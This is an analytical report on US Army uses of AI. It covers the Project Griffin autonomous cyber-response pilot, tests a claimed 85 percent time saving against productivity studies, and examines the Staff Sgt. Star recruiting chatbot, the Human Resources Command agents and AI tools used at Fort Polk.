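Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the secretary of the Army, hosted the exercise. His office then identified about 20 possible capabilities and chose three projects, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. The first would extend Panoptic Junction, an existing AI system that spots potential threats, so that it also acts on them. The second would use agents to test the security of the Army's network and its vendors. The third, Project Griffin, is meant to respond to attacks automatically.

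### Project Griffin

The Army wants Project Griffin to produce a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. According to the Army's call for solutions, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, IRON must take in security alerts from many sources in near real time and separate real threats from false ones. It must then act by itself, for example by isolating a computer or blocking malicious traffic, and open or update a service ticket to record each action.

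In the supply clerk example, IRON would receive the alert about the login, judge whether it was hostile, cut the laptop off the network and log what it had done, without anyone having to read the alert first. It would work through security software the Army already has, such as Microsoft Defender.

The planned actions fall into seven groups, from temporary firewall blocks to patching, according to DefenseScoop. Lifting a wrong firewall block takes moments, but a patch that crashes a server can take a day to fix, so administrators would set a minimum confidence score that the software must reach before it responds at a given level. For example, a unit might allow a temporary block at 70 percent confidence but require 95 percent before IRON isolates a server. These thresholds work only if the software is right about as often as its confidence scores imply, which the Army would have to check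 on its own alerts.

The Army also asked for a master switch that stops pending actions within seconds and an undo function that reverses actions already taken. The undo function could matter a great deal to a division. A commander can delay a network change that a higher headquarters orders, but if software isolates a laptop in seconds, the staff would have no time to object and could only ask for it to be reconnected.

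Cost and security were the Army's other concerns. Wayne Sok, the product manager for defensive cyber warfare, warned companies against offering a pilot that looks great and then running up token charges. He also did not want the agents to give attackers a new way in.

Companies had only about a week to submit their first written proposals, from around 20 August to 27 August. The Army still received more than 100, which it narrowed to ten companies and then two. In late October it announced the winners, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). Amazon Web Services had taken part in the April exercise. World Wide Technology was not among the participants Axios named, although two had asked to stay anonymous. World Wide Technology is working with a smaller company, Crogl, on software that connects agents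 to the tools and data cyber teams already use.

The pilot is worth $2.6 million in total, enough to build and test a prototype but hardly enough to cover the whole Army network. If the pilot succeeds, ARCYBER will run the system through another of its units, Task Force Secure. Harper gives no date for putting the system on a live network, so Griffin was still a plan with two suppliers when the 101st's figure appeared in November.

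How much IRON will do alone is also unsettled. The call for solutions asks for an autonomous system, but in August Pugh described agents that would respond together with a human operator and perhaps, in the future, by themselves.

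## What a cut from 100 hours to 15 can show

Going from 100 hours to 15 saves 85 hours, or 85 percent of the time, and makes the job about 6.7 times as fast. But the speaker may well have rounded both numbers. If "100" could mean anything from 80 to 120 hours and "15" anything from 10 to 20, the cut is between 75 and 92 percent, and the job is between 4 and 12 times as fast. The percentage is safer to quote because rounding distorts it much less than the speedup.

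### Which hours, and which runs

Labor hours are the time people spend working on a task. Elapsed time is the total time from start to finish, including days when a draft sits in an inbox. One hundred labor hours is two and a half weeks of work for one person, while 100 elapsed hours is just over four days, most of which could be waiting.

Suppose a compliance report takes ten hours of work and another 90 hours of waiting for data from five battalions. An agent that reads a shared inventory could cut the total to 15 hours, even if the staff still did the same ten hours of work. The shorter wait would help if the report concerned a flaw that an attacker could use in the meantime, but it would free almost no staff time for other duties.

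Labor hours and clock hours are easy to mix up, and the mistake is hard to spot. If five people used to work 20 hours each, and three people now finish the job by working full time for 15 clock hours, the labor has fallen from 100 hours to 45. That is a cut of 55 percent, not the 85 percent found by comparing 100 with 15.

Even if both figures count the same kind of hour, the saving depends on which runs are compared. One run may take 140 hours and the next 60. Comparing the slowest old run with the fastest new one exaggerates the saving, and people can do this honestly because they remember the worst run best. It is also possible that nobody timed the old process. Soldiers don't bill by the hour, so the 100 hours could easily be someone's recollection.

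### How much of the work the agent must do

The new total also depends on how much of the job the agent takes over and how long people spend checking its output. A simple formula connects them:

T = 100[(1 − p) + p/s] + v

T is the new total in hours. The agent takes over a share p of the original work and does it s times as fast as people did. People do the rest at the old speed and spend v more hours checking. If p = 0.6, s = 10 and v = 5, people still do 40 hours of the old work, the agent's part takes 6 hours and checking takes 5. The total is 51 hours, about half the original 100, even though the agent does 60% of the work ten times as fast.

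Reaching 15 hours requires a much larger share. Setting T to 15 gives p = (85 + v) / [100(1 − 1/s)].

| Speed-up on the agent's part | Added checking | Share of the old work the agent must take over |
|---|---|---|
| So fast that it takes no time | None | 85% |
| 10 times | None | About 94% |
| 20 times | 5 hours | About 95% |
| 20 times | 10 hours | 100% |

A faster model barely helps once most of the remaining hours are human work. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If the staff spend 20 of the 100 hours phoning brigades and looking for laptops in storage containers, a text-only agent can't bring the total below 20 hours.

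So if the 101st counted labor hours, and did so correctly, then either its workflow was almost entirely reading, comparing and writing, or part of the saving came from reorganizing the work, which the formula doesn't include.

The same reasoning applies to much larger claims. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still estimates that a researcher's output more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modeling behind this estimate.

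### Building costs and missed errors

The formula leaves out the cost of building the agent and the consequences of its mistakes. The following examples use invented numbers to show how much each could matter.

Suppose one soldier and two specialists each spend two 40-hour weeks building and testing the agent, 240 hours in all. If each run saves 85 hours, the total saved exceeds the time spent on the third run. A weekly job would reach that point in three weeks, but an annual inspection wouldn't until the third year, when most of the people who built the agent will have changed posts.

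Tokens cost money too. If an hour of staff time costs $50, cutting 85 hours saves $4,250. A token bill of $200 per run would barely reduce that saving, but one of $4,000 would use up nearly all of it.

Errors can add more hours than either. Suppose each run has to find 1,000 computers with an unpatched flaw. Staff working by hand miss two of them on average, and staff using the agent miss five. If one missed computer in ten lets an intruder in, and each intrusion takes 300 hours to clean up, each miss adds an average of 30 hours of work. The three extra misses then add 90 hours, slightly more than the agent saved.

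In that example, accuracy fell only from 99.8 percent to 99.5 percent, a difference nobody would notice by reading a few finished reports. But a tired clerk may miss more computers than the software does, and then the real saving is larger than 85 hours.

### The Army's 300,000 personnel descriptions

An earlier Army claim is easier to test because it includes both the numbers and the method behind them. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025) introduces a generative AI platform from the company Ask Sage. Staff had the platform write the article as a demonstration. Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer of the Army's cloud agency, said the Army used the platform to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. The article compares this with a person taking about ten minutes to review each one, "amounting to 50,000 hours (or 5.7 years)".

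Three hundred thousand times ten minutes is indeed 50,000 hours, but that equals 5.7 years only for someone who works 24 hours a day. A person with a 40-hour week and no holidays would need about 24 years, so the Army understated its result.

The ten-minute figure is a bigger problem because it seems to be an assumption. If a clerk needs only three minutes for a routine description, the total falls from 50,000 hours to 15,000. The week is elapsed time and the 50,000 hours are labor, so their ratio isn't a meaningful speed-up. A fair comparison needs the labor that went into that week, which the article doesn't give.

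Most of that labor would probably be checking. At one minute per description, checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or a week's work for 125 people. Checking a random 1 percent for ten minutes each would take only 500 hours and give a decent estimate of the error rate. The Army published neither an error rate nor a checking time. If 2 percent of the descriptions were wrong, 6,000 people would have a faulty record.

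The Army also probably would never have spent 50,000 hours doing this by hand. If it would otherwise have left the old descriptions in place, the platform produced something new but saved few hours, which can still be a good use of AI. The count of 300,000 is the most solid part of the claim, and it shows that the software can handle more routine text than any personnel office could.

The 101st's figure has one advantage over this. A unit apparently already did the job, so someone could have timed the old process.

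### Trials with software developers

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, even just after using it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each of the 246 tasks, so that hard and easy tasks would be split about evenly between those done with AI and those done without it.

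The tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40 percent.

Some of the lost time falls under v in the formula. In the screen recordings, the programmers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written and another 4 percent waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Many also said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects, the kind an experienced sergeant has about a staff section's work.

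The slowdown is weak evidence about the 101st, since the models of early 2025 were far weaker than those available in November 2026. Users are more likely to still misjudge how much time AI saves them. These programmers thought AI had cut 100 hours of work to 80 when it had raised them to 119, so they underestimated the time by a factor of about 1.5. If someone at Fort Campbell guessed the 15 hours and was wrong by the same factor, the true number would be about 22. That would still be a cut of 78 percent, so an error of this size could exaggerate the 101st's saving but not account for all of it.

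METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took an estimated 4 percent less (METR, 2026). The margins of error are wide enough that the true effect could be zero in either group.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The trial didn't measure that 90 percent cut, which is close to the one at Fort Campbell. Small average effects in trials like this one are therefore weak evidence against a large saving on one well-chosen job.

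Data from the tasks that did enter the trial suggest more modest gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmers could tell roughly where AI would help more, but the measured gain was small even on those tasks.

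The second trial also had a timekeeping problem that any unit with an agent will face. Some programmers worked on something else while their agents ran, and then found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If a soldier starts the agent, answers email for two hours and comes back to check the draft, those two hours are elapsed time but not labor on that task, and two honest people could log them differently.

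Newer studies suggest larger gains but use weaker methods. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI multiplied their speed by a median of three, but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

Epoch AI, a research group, looked instead at finished work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. For an eight-hour day, that is more than three times the normal output. But three AI models estimated those hours, and nobody did the same work by hand to check them. The contributors are also probably unusually good at using AI coding tools, since they work on one.

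Saving one person time can also create work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites activity records from 22,000 programmers that the company Faros AI collected. Individual programmers kept their gains, but review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than those gains. Faros sells software for tracking programmers' work, so it has an interest in finding problems that managers need to track. Still, the division should check whether its own figure leaves out work passed to others. If the cyber staff finish in 15 hours and the regional cyber center then spends ten more sorting out their reports, the total is 25 hours.

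### Office staff in the British government

Two British evaluations cover work closer to that of a headquarters staff. Both tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, in late 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers a trial with 20,000 government employees. The 7,115 who answered a survey estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. They chose from ranges of minutes, and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the highest range as 60 minutes. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports a smaller average of 19 minutes from a separate trial with 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions.

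Twenty-six minutes is about 5 percent of an eight-hour day. This is consistent with the 101st's much larger cut, because the British average covers the whole workday, including meetings, while the 101st picked one workflow and built an agent for it.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is smaller but more careful. Three hundred staff kept usable diaries recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. Evaluators also watched a few people do set tasks with and without Copilot, and an analyst scored the results without knowing which were done with Copilot.

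| Task | Hours saved per task in diaries, before and after correction | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy out of 5, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing research or reports | 1.6, then 0.8 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 and 2.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0, then 0.6 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8, then 0 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 and 5 |
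| Emails | 0.2, then 0.2 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 and 4 |

Only 11 people took part in the observed sessions, so one slow worker could change any of these times. The most encouraging result for the 101st is in summarizing, where Copilot users took 70 percent less time and were more accurate. This suggests that a very large cut is possible for some kinds of reading and writing. For data analysis, people reported in their diaries that they saved two hours per task, but under observation Copilot users were slower and less accurate. A compliance workflow involves both kinds of work, and working with lists of machines and patches is closer to data analysis.

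Copilot users finished the presentations more than seven minutes sooner, but their accuracy score was 1.5, against 5 for the others. An evaluation that measured only time would have recorded a success and missed the lower accuracy.

Pentagon claims about quality tend to be less formal. Collins reports that Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report to Congress. About a week later, the team told him it was their best report in five years. That may be true, but the team was judging its own work.

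The British department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, although it had collected little data on that question. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either.

### The Navy's contest

The U.S. Navy has a written method for measuring time savings like the 101st's. A March 2026 memo set up an AI Efficiency Challenge in which sailors, Marines and civilian staff compete to save time with AI. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition* lists its four steps. A command times a routine workflow without AI, times the same tasks with AI, checks that the results are still good, and logs the figures in a central portal.

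These steps address several of the gaps in the Fort Campbell claim. They include a measured baseline, a comparison on the same tasks, and a separate step for quality. The portal should also let others look up where a figure came from. However, the four steps as published don't specify whether the hours are labor or elapsed time, or whether they include checking.

The bigger weakness is that it is a competition. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, who co-wrote the memo, calls it "an ROI contest", meaning return on investment. According to AFCEA, the memo promises recognition for the "greatest measurable time savings". In a big field, the largest savings will include some real breakthroughs and some cases with a slow baseline or a lucky run. The contestants also time themselves. If the same person does the task by hand first and then with AI, practice alone will make the second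 attempt faster. Having half the contestants start with AI would correct for that.

Edwards (2026), in *Justin Fanelli on Navy's AI Efficiency Challenge*, says the Navy wants repeatable entries. This is useful because a second command that tries the same agent will soon find out whether the saving was a fluke. Fanelli's first success story was a senior chief in a helicopter squadron who found several ways to save time. He praised her for bringing "the numbers to prove it", but the published accounts don't include those numbers.

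The Navy's memo came out two months before the Pentagon announced the GenAI Task Force, so the team at Fort Campbell could have used the memo's method, but it is unclear whether the team did.

### Measurements that would confirm the figure

The 101st could check its claim with reasonable effort. It would first define where the workflow starts and ends. Everyone who works on it would then log their labor hours, listing checking and corrections separately, and one person would record the clock times when the workflow starts and finishes. Anyone at a higher headquarters who has to correct the product would also log their hours.

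If the job recurs often, the staff could randomly assign three of the next six runs to the agent and do the other three the old way. If the agent made no difference, the chance that its three runs would all be faster than the three manual ones is 1 in 20. The test would take about 255 hours more than using the agent for all six runs, since each manual run takes 85 hours longer. Five runs of each kind would lower the chance of a lucky result to 1 in 252 but raise the extra time to 425 hours. Three of each is probably enough to test for a saving as large as the one the task force leader described.

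A yearly job would take too long to test this way, so the staff would have to repeat old cases with people who hadn't worked on them the first time.

Testing quality takes a larger sample than testing speed, because serious errors are rare. An experienced officer should score the finished products without knowing which ones the agent helped make, and someone should plant known faults in the material to see how many each method catches. If the agent catches all 60 planted faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. With no misses, a rough upper limit at 95 percent confidence is three divided by the number of faults. Ruling out a miss rate above half a percent, the rate in the example of the unpatched computers, would therefore take about 600 faults and no misses. A unit can fairly easily plant that many in a copy of an inventory list, but not in a narrative report.

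The division should also publish the hours it spent building the agent, the token bill and the number of runs per year, so that other units can work out whether the agent is worth copying. It should time the workflow again six months later, after the builders have left and the model has changed.

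## AI tools for Army recruiters and personnel staff

Recruiting and personnel offices work from long rulebooks, so their staff spend much of the day reading and comparing text, which language models do well. The Army has described its AI tools for these offices in more detail than it has described the agent at Fort Campbell. So far, the tools mostly find and explain rules, and staff do the rest of the work.

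### The rules a recruiter works from

A recruiter's main rulebook is the U.S. Army's *Regular Army and Reserve Components Enlistment Program* (2026), better known as Army Regulation 601-210. Its more than 150 pages set out who may enlist, which problems need a waiver (permission to enlist despite a disqualifying fact), who can grant one, and what paperwork the request must include.

Even a simple subject can take several lookups. The following marijuana rules, for example, are up to ten pages apart. An applicant with one conviction for possessing marijuana no longer needs a waiver, but an applicant with two does. Anyone who tests positive for marijuana at the entrance physical has to wait 90 days for another test, and a second positive result bars them from the Army for good. An applicant who used cannabis in the 120 days before applying can't take a job under the Personnel Reliability Program,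 which covers work with nuclear weapons, among other things.

The regulation also changes over time, and the current version, dated 20 March 2026, lists 11 changes from the November 2023 version. *Army raises enlistment age to 42, eases marijuana restrictions* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that it no longer requires a waiver for a single marijuana conviction and that it raised the maximum age from 35 to 42. According to *What to know about the Army's updated enlistment age guidelines* (Axios, 2026), the update added a policy to the regulation that the Army had already set in 2023. A recruiter who relied on the regulation alone could have been behind Army policy for more than two years.

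Mistakes can delay an applicant by months. Once a commander turns down a waiver request, the recruiter normally can't resubmit it for six months. An applicant aged 42 and a half would turn 43 by the end of that wait, and the Army allows no exceptions to the age limit. If the recruiter misreports an applicant's earlier aptitude tests, the Army can throw out the new score and won't approve an immediate retest. Military law also punishes recruiters who knowingly enlist an ineligible person.

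Some applicants give up. Kate Kuzminski, who studies military recruiting at the Center for a New American Security, told Nieberg that needing fewer waivers would speed up the whole process and help the Army keep interested candidates.

Looking up rules is only part of the delay. The U.S. Army study *The Army Continuous Process Improvement Office (CPIO) Leads Short Study* found that the medical pre-screening of applicants could involve 62 steps and took between 14 and 60 days. Much of that time is probably spent waiting, which faster answers about rules wouldn't shorten.

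### Staff Sgt. Star

To speed up the lookups, the Army built a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star. It runs inside the Accessions Information Environment, the Army's recruiting software, and is available only to that software's authorized users. The office that runs the software built the chatbot in under three months, according to *AI-powered chatbot helps streamline Army recruiting* (Dietz, 2026), an official Army account.

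Recruiters ask the chatbot about policies, procedures and regulations, or how to fill out a particular waiver, instead of searching manuals or calling a help desk. It draws on recruiting regulations, policy documents and guides to the software itself, which the developers choose and upload as documents, spreadsheets or images. The team expanded the chatbot after early users wanted more from it, and now aims to release updates every two weeks.

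Staff Sgt. Star takes its name from Sgt. Star, short for "Strong, Trained And Ready", which the Army put on its recruiting website in August 2006 to guide would-be recruits and take over from live chat. Route Fifty's *'Star' power* (2007) reports that live chats fell, traffic rose and the average visit became nearly four times as long. Long visits suited a website meant to interest young people in the Army, but they would be a bad sign for Staff Sgt. Star, because recruiters want an answer so they can get back to work. A visitor who got a poor answer in 2006 would also have met a recruiter who could have corrected it before the visitor enlisted, whereas Staff Sgt. Star's users are the recruiters themselves.

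The chatbot Staff Sgt. Star had about 12,000 authorized users in July 2026, and the Army expected as many as 28,000 by November. In October, *Army exceeds recruiting projections, revamps approach, harnesses AI* (Lacdan, 2026) still gave the figure as about 12,000 and described the program as a pilot. Either the number had barely changed in three months or the article reused the July figure. The figure counts everyone authorized to use the chatbot, whether or not they use it. The Army has not published how many questions users ask, how many hours they save or how often the answers are right.

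Jeffrey Faulkner, the software's deputy product lead, told Dietz that the team wants the chatbot to perform tasks as well as answer questions. It might then fill out a waiver request instead of explaining how.

### From a question to an answer

Dietz doesn't name the technique behind Staff Sgt. Star, but the description fits retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents for relevant passages and the model answers from them. Dietz writes that the chatbot is "trained on" recruiting resources, but its developers remove outdated material by deleting files. Deleting a file wouldn't undo training in the usual sense, which changes the model itself, so the documents are most likely stored outside the model.

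In a hypothetical case based on real enlistment rules, a recruiter asks whether a 38-year-old applicant can enlist while on unsupervised probation for disorderly conduct. She has paid her fine and has never served before.

Before anyone can ask a question, the software has to split the regulation into passages, perhaps one for each numbered paragraph. Paragraph 4-35, on unsupervised probation, gives the conditions for enlisting in one part and lists the eligible offenses in the next. If the software splits the paragraph between these parts, neither passage alone is enough to determine whether someone on unsupervised probation can enlist.

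The next step is to build the index. A second, smaller model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software stores each embedding with the passage, its paragraph number and, ideally, its date. Many systems also keep an ordinary word index, which is better for finding exact terms such as form numbers.

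When the recruiter's question arrives, the software turns it into an embedding too and compares it with every passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a passage. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common. The software then picks the passages with the highest scores, such as the top five. For this question they might include the age limit, the general bar on people under probation, the table of minor offenses and, with luck, paragraph 4-35. A high score means only that a passage covers the same subject as the question, so the passage may still be out of date or not answer the question.

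The software then puts the five passages and the question into one prompt, which instructs the model to answer only from those passages, cite the paragraphs it uses, and indicate if the passages don't contain the answer. The model keeps nothing from this exchange, so the next question starts with a new search.

A good answer is "probably yes". Paragraph 2-3 allows applicants up to and including age 42. Paragraph 4-35 lets someone on unsupervised probation for disorderly conduct enlist if she has paid all fines, completed every other condition, has no restriction on her movement and faces no further court action. The answer should also prompt the recruiter to find out the original charge, because the exception applies only if that charge was disorderly conduct. If the police first charged her with assault and she pleaded to something lesser, it may not apply. The recruiter can then check both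 paragraphs.

### How the answer can go wrong

If the 2023 regulation is still in the collection, the model may answer from it that a 38-year-old is over the limit, because the old paragraph on age closely resembles the new one and gets almost the same score. According to Dietz, a developer "simply removes" a reference that is out of date. That works if the developer knows every file that repeats the old rule, including slides and spreadsheets. The developer also needs to check when each rule takes effect, since the current regulation came out on 20 March but was not in force until 20 April.

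The search may also miss the exception in paragraph 4-35. Paragraph 4-22 lists probation among the disqualifications that cannot be waived, and paragraph 4-33 repeats that people on probation are ineligible. Neither refers to paragraph 4-35, which comes six pages after paragraph 4-22. If the search finds those two paragraphs but not the exception, the model will answer "no" and cite paragraph 4-22. Checking the citation won't reveal the missed exception, because paragraph 4-22 supports the answer.

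A wrong "no" is probably the most damaging of these errors, because the applicant goes home and nobody reviews the case. There are more chances to catch a wrong "yes". For example, a guidance counselor has to examine the applicant's documents before the applicant arrives at the processing station to enlist.

A citation can also fail to support a correct answer. The model might say that the applicant can enlist and cite paragraph 4-9, whose table of minor offenses includes disorderly conduct. But that paragraph doesn't cover probation. If the recruiter applies the same reasoning to the next applicant, who is on unsupervised probation for being drunk in public, the answer will be wrong, because that offense is in the table but not among the exceptions in paragraph 4-35.

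The regulation doesn't cover some questions. For example, if the local police suspect an applicant but haven't charged him, the recruiter has to ask for a decision through the chain of command. The chatbot should tell the recruiter to do that instead of producing a confident reply from the highest-scoring passages.

Lawyers use similar tools, which search legal databases before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis had advertised legal citations free of hallucinations, but the rate across the products tested ranged from 17 to 33 percent of answers. GPT-4 without a legal database did worse, so the search helped.

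Staff Sgt. Star may well do much better, because those tests date from 2024, when models were far weaker, and a collection of recruiting rules is tiny compared with American case law. But even a better model will miss an exception if the search doesn't give it the relevant passage. Even if only 2 percent of answers were wrong, recruiters would get 240 wrong answers a week if each of 12,000 users asked one question a week. The Army could estimate the real error rate by running a few hundred old help desk questions with known answers through the chatbot.

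### The October recruiting results

Lacdan's October report describes a very good year for recruiting. The Army met its annual target for active-duty recruits in May, four months early. *US Army meets FY26 recruiting goals* puts the number of contracts at more than 61,500. The Army Reserve met its recruiting goal, 14,322, for the first time in ten years, and the National Guard signed 37,654 recruits against a target of 37,155. The Army also met its Special Forces target for the first time since 2011, with 2,963 recruits against a goal of 2,839.

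Staff Sgt. Star is the only AI program in the report, although the headline refers to the Army "harnessing" AI. Nothing in the report shows that the program caused the better results. Lt. Gen. Johnny Davis, who leads Army Recruiting Command, said that the Army had rethought recruiting from the recruiter's point of view and given recruiters more incentives. The Army promoted 431 sergeants who had completed the recruiter course and offered a $5,000 lump sum for completing it within 120 days. Davis also credited the return of the slogan "be all you can be". In its earlier announcement of the active-duty result, the Army likewise credited outreach, career incentives and a focus on technical skills.

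The timing also makes a large effect from the chatbot less likely. Neither Dietz nor Lacdan gives a launch date, and the chatbot may have had little time to help before the Army met its active-duty target in May. By then the Army had been overhauling its recruiting for several years, after missing its goals in 2022 and 2023. The changes included a preparatory course for applicants who fell short of its fitness or academic standards. In March it made more people eligible to enlist.

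The Army could test the chatbot's effect during the planned growth from 12,000 users to 28,000. It could give the chatbot to randomly chosen recruiting stations a few months before the others, then compare how many waiver requests came back with errors and how long applicants waited. Waiver errors are a better measure than total enlistments, which depend on pay, the job market and much else that the chatbot can't affect.

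### GAMECHANGER

Some of the rules that recruiters need are outside Army documents. The enlistment regulation refers them to a Defense Department instruction for medical standards and to a department manual for some testing rules. Pentagon staff had a search engine for department policy called GAMECHANGER, which the government built with the contractor Booz Allen. A developer quoted in a Brookings case study called it a "Google for DOD policies". The Pentagon's chief AI office, CDAO, counted more than 50,000 documents from over 40 sources in GAMECHANGER and more than 17,000 users.

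The office closed the old application on 26 June 2026 and moved its policy search to GenAI.mil, starting with Google's Gemini. CDAO (2026) announced a beta version for the same day and the full service for later in the summer. The move gives far more people access to the documents.

It may also give them a language model's answer instead of a search engine's list of documents to read. This is quicker, but the model can fail in all the ways that a recruiting chatbot can. The risk may be higher with 50,000 documents, because a department-wide policy and a service's own regulation can differ on the same subject.

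CDAO says GAMECHANGER often cuts research time "from months down to hours" but gives no example or method. If the 101st's Fort Campbell agent runs on GenAI.mil, it may be able to search the same policy documents as GAMECHANGER, which would help with compliance work.

### Agents for Human Resources Command

Once a recruit is in the Army, Human Resources Command handles assignments, promotions, benefits and records. In August 2026 the software company Salesforce announced that the command would use Salesforce's AI agents, in a press release titled *U.S. Army Human Resources Command Deploys Agentforce to Deliver 24/7 AI-Powered Support* (2026). Nearly everything public about the project comes from the company.

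The agents were not yet at work, despite the release's title. Its text describes what they "will" do: answer routine questions at any hour, find policy and career information in approved Army sources, summarize case histories, and help send cases to the right office. Staff can still take over complex matters, such as those involving benefits, and keep the authority to decide.

The Pentagon had cleared the agents' platform for Impact Level 5, the same security grade as GenAI.mil. DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized ‘AI agents’ across DOD* (2026) reports that, to get the clearance, Salesforce had to attest that it had switched off models from Anthropic, which is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude.

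Salesforce's release projects savings of about $6 million a year from the Digital Front Door, a Salesforce platform that replaces older personnel systems, "before a single Agentforce agent is deployed". Military Times (2026) instead attributes the savings to the agents. The amount is modest for a command with more than 3,000 analysts and personnel specialists, at about $2,000 a year for each.

The release also projects more than 55 million agent conversations a month at full scale, though DefenseScoop reports the number as the company's estimate of what the command already handles. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with the release's other figures. Salesforce says the command serves 9.2 million soldiers, veterans and family members, so they would need to average about six conversations each a month. The command processes a little over 1,500 cases a day, or roughly 45,000 a month. One case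 can involve several conversations, and many questions never become cases, but 55 million is about 1,200 times the monthly number of cases.

The summaries are the most believable part of the plan. An analyst who opens a case may have to read years of letters and notes, and a summary could save much of that time on each of the 1,500 daily cases. Salesforce expects that with the summaries, analysts will no longer need to review long histories by hand. The command would still need to check a sample of summaries against the full files for omissions.

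Answering soldiers and their families directly is riskier. A recruiter knows the subject and may notice when Staff Sgt. Star gives an odd answer, but a spouse asking about benefits usually can't. Military Times cites an early review of the commercial version by Ryan Von of Salesforce Ben, a publication about Salesforce products. Von found the demonstrations promising but suggested that the AI did best with routine, keyword-based requests and struggled with complex ones, such as personalized recommendations. Asking when a form is due is routine, but asking whether to take an assignment before a promotion board meets is not.

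## Errors, security and who answers for them

Some soldiers of the 101st had tried language models under pressure before the Fort Campbell figure appeared. In April 2026 the division's 3rd Mobile Brigade took AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force nicknamed Geronimo. The brigade's commander, Col. Bell, had spent a year at Duke University researching AI and autonomous weapons. In the U.S. Army transcript of his June interview, he describes fairly specifically where the tools helped and where his staff did without them.

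### What got faster at Fort Polk

The brigade's personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics sections each built their own bot. Bell said they "trained" language models on doctrine and the unit's own procedures and formats, but staff officers probably attached those documents as reference files rather than changing a model. He didn't list the signal section, which runs a brigade's network, so he wasn't describing cyber work. But his account shows that soldiers of the 101st were building such tools before the Pentagon announced the task force in May.

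The intelligence bot had the most material to process. Drone sensors generated more than 25,000 spot reports over ten days. If each took a minute to read, the brigade would have needed about five people reading eight hours a day. Bell said AI processed all of the reports, but he didn't say how many it misread or whether its summaries left out anything important.

Orders also went out sooner. In under half an hour after an order arrived from division, the brigade could send its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing. The staff used some of the time saved for wargaming, or playing through a plan against the enemy's likely reactions, and averaged a little over four hours of it.

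Bell said that for the defensive phase, "ours was done 72 hours ahead of time." Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* applies this to the battalions' orders. In the transcript, Bell seems to mean the brigade's own order, which would have given the battalions three days to plan, build obstacles and rehearse. He said brigades at Fort Polk normally publish that order at about the time Geronimo sends out its scouts.

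Bell gave no times for the same staff working without AI, and the brigade also protected its planners by removing Wi-Fi and Bluetooth from its two command posts and moving the posts every 18 to 30 hours. Geronimo never found either one. A staff the enemy can't find will finish its orders sooner, with or without a language model. AI was probably the main reason the warning order took half an hour, since that work is largely drafting, but it probably had less to do with the three days.

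### What the staff did without AI

Bell himself handled the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation has to achieve. His staff also used no AI to work out the courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses between. Bell explained that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space."

A tactical plan depends on things like which ridge hides a platoon and which field turns to mud. A model trained mostly on text can describe a ridge well and still put the machine gun on the wrong side of it. But Bell didn't describe a plan that went wrong for this reason, so it's unclear whether the staff tried AI for tactical planning and gave up or ruled it out from the start.

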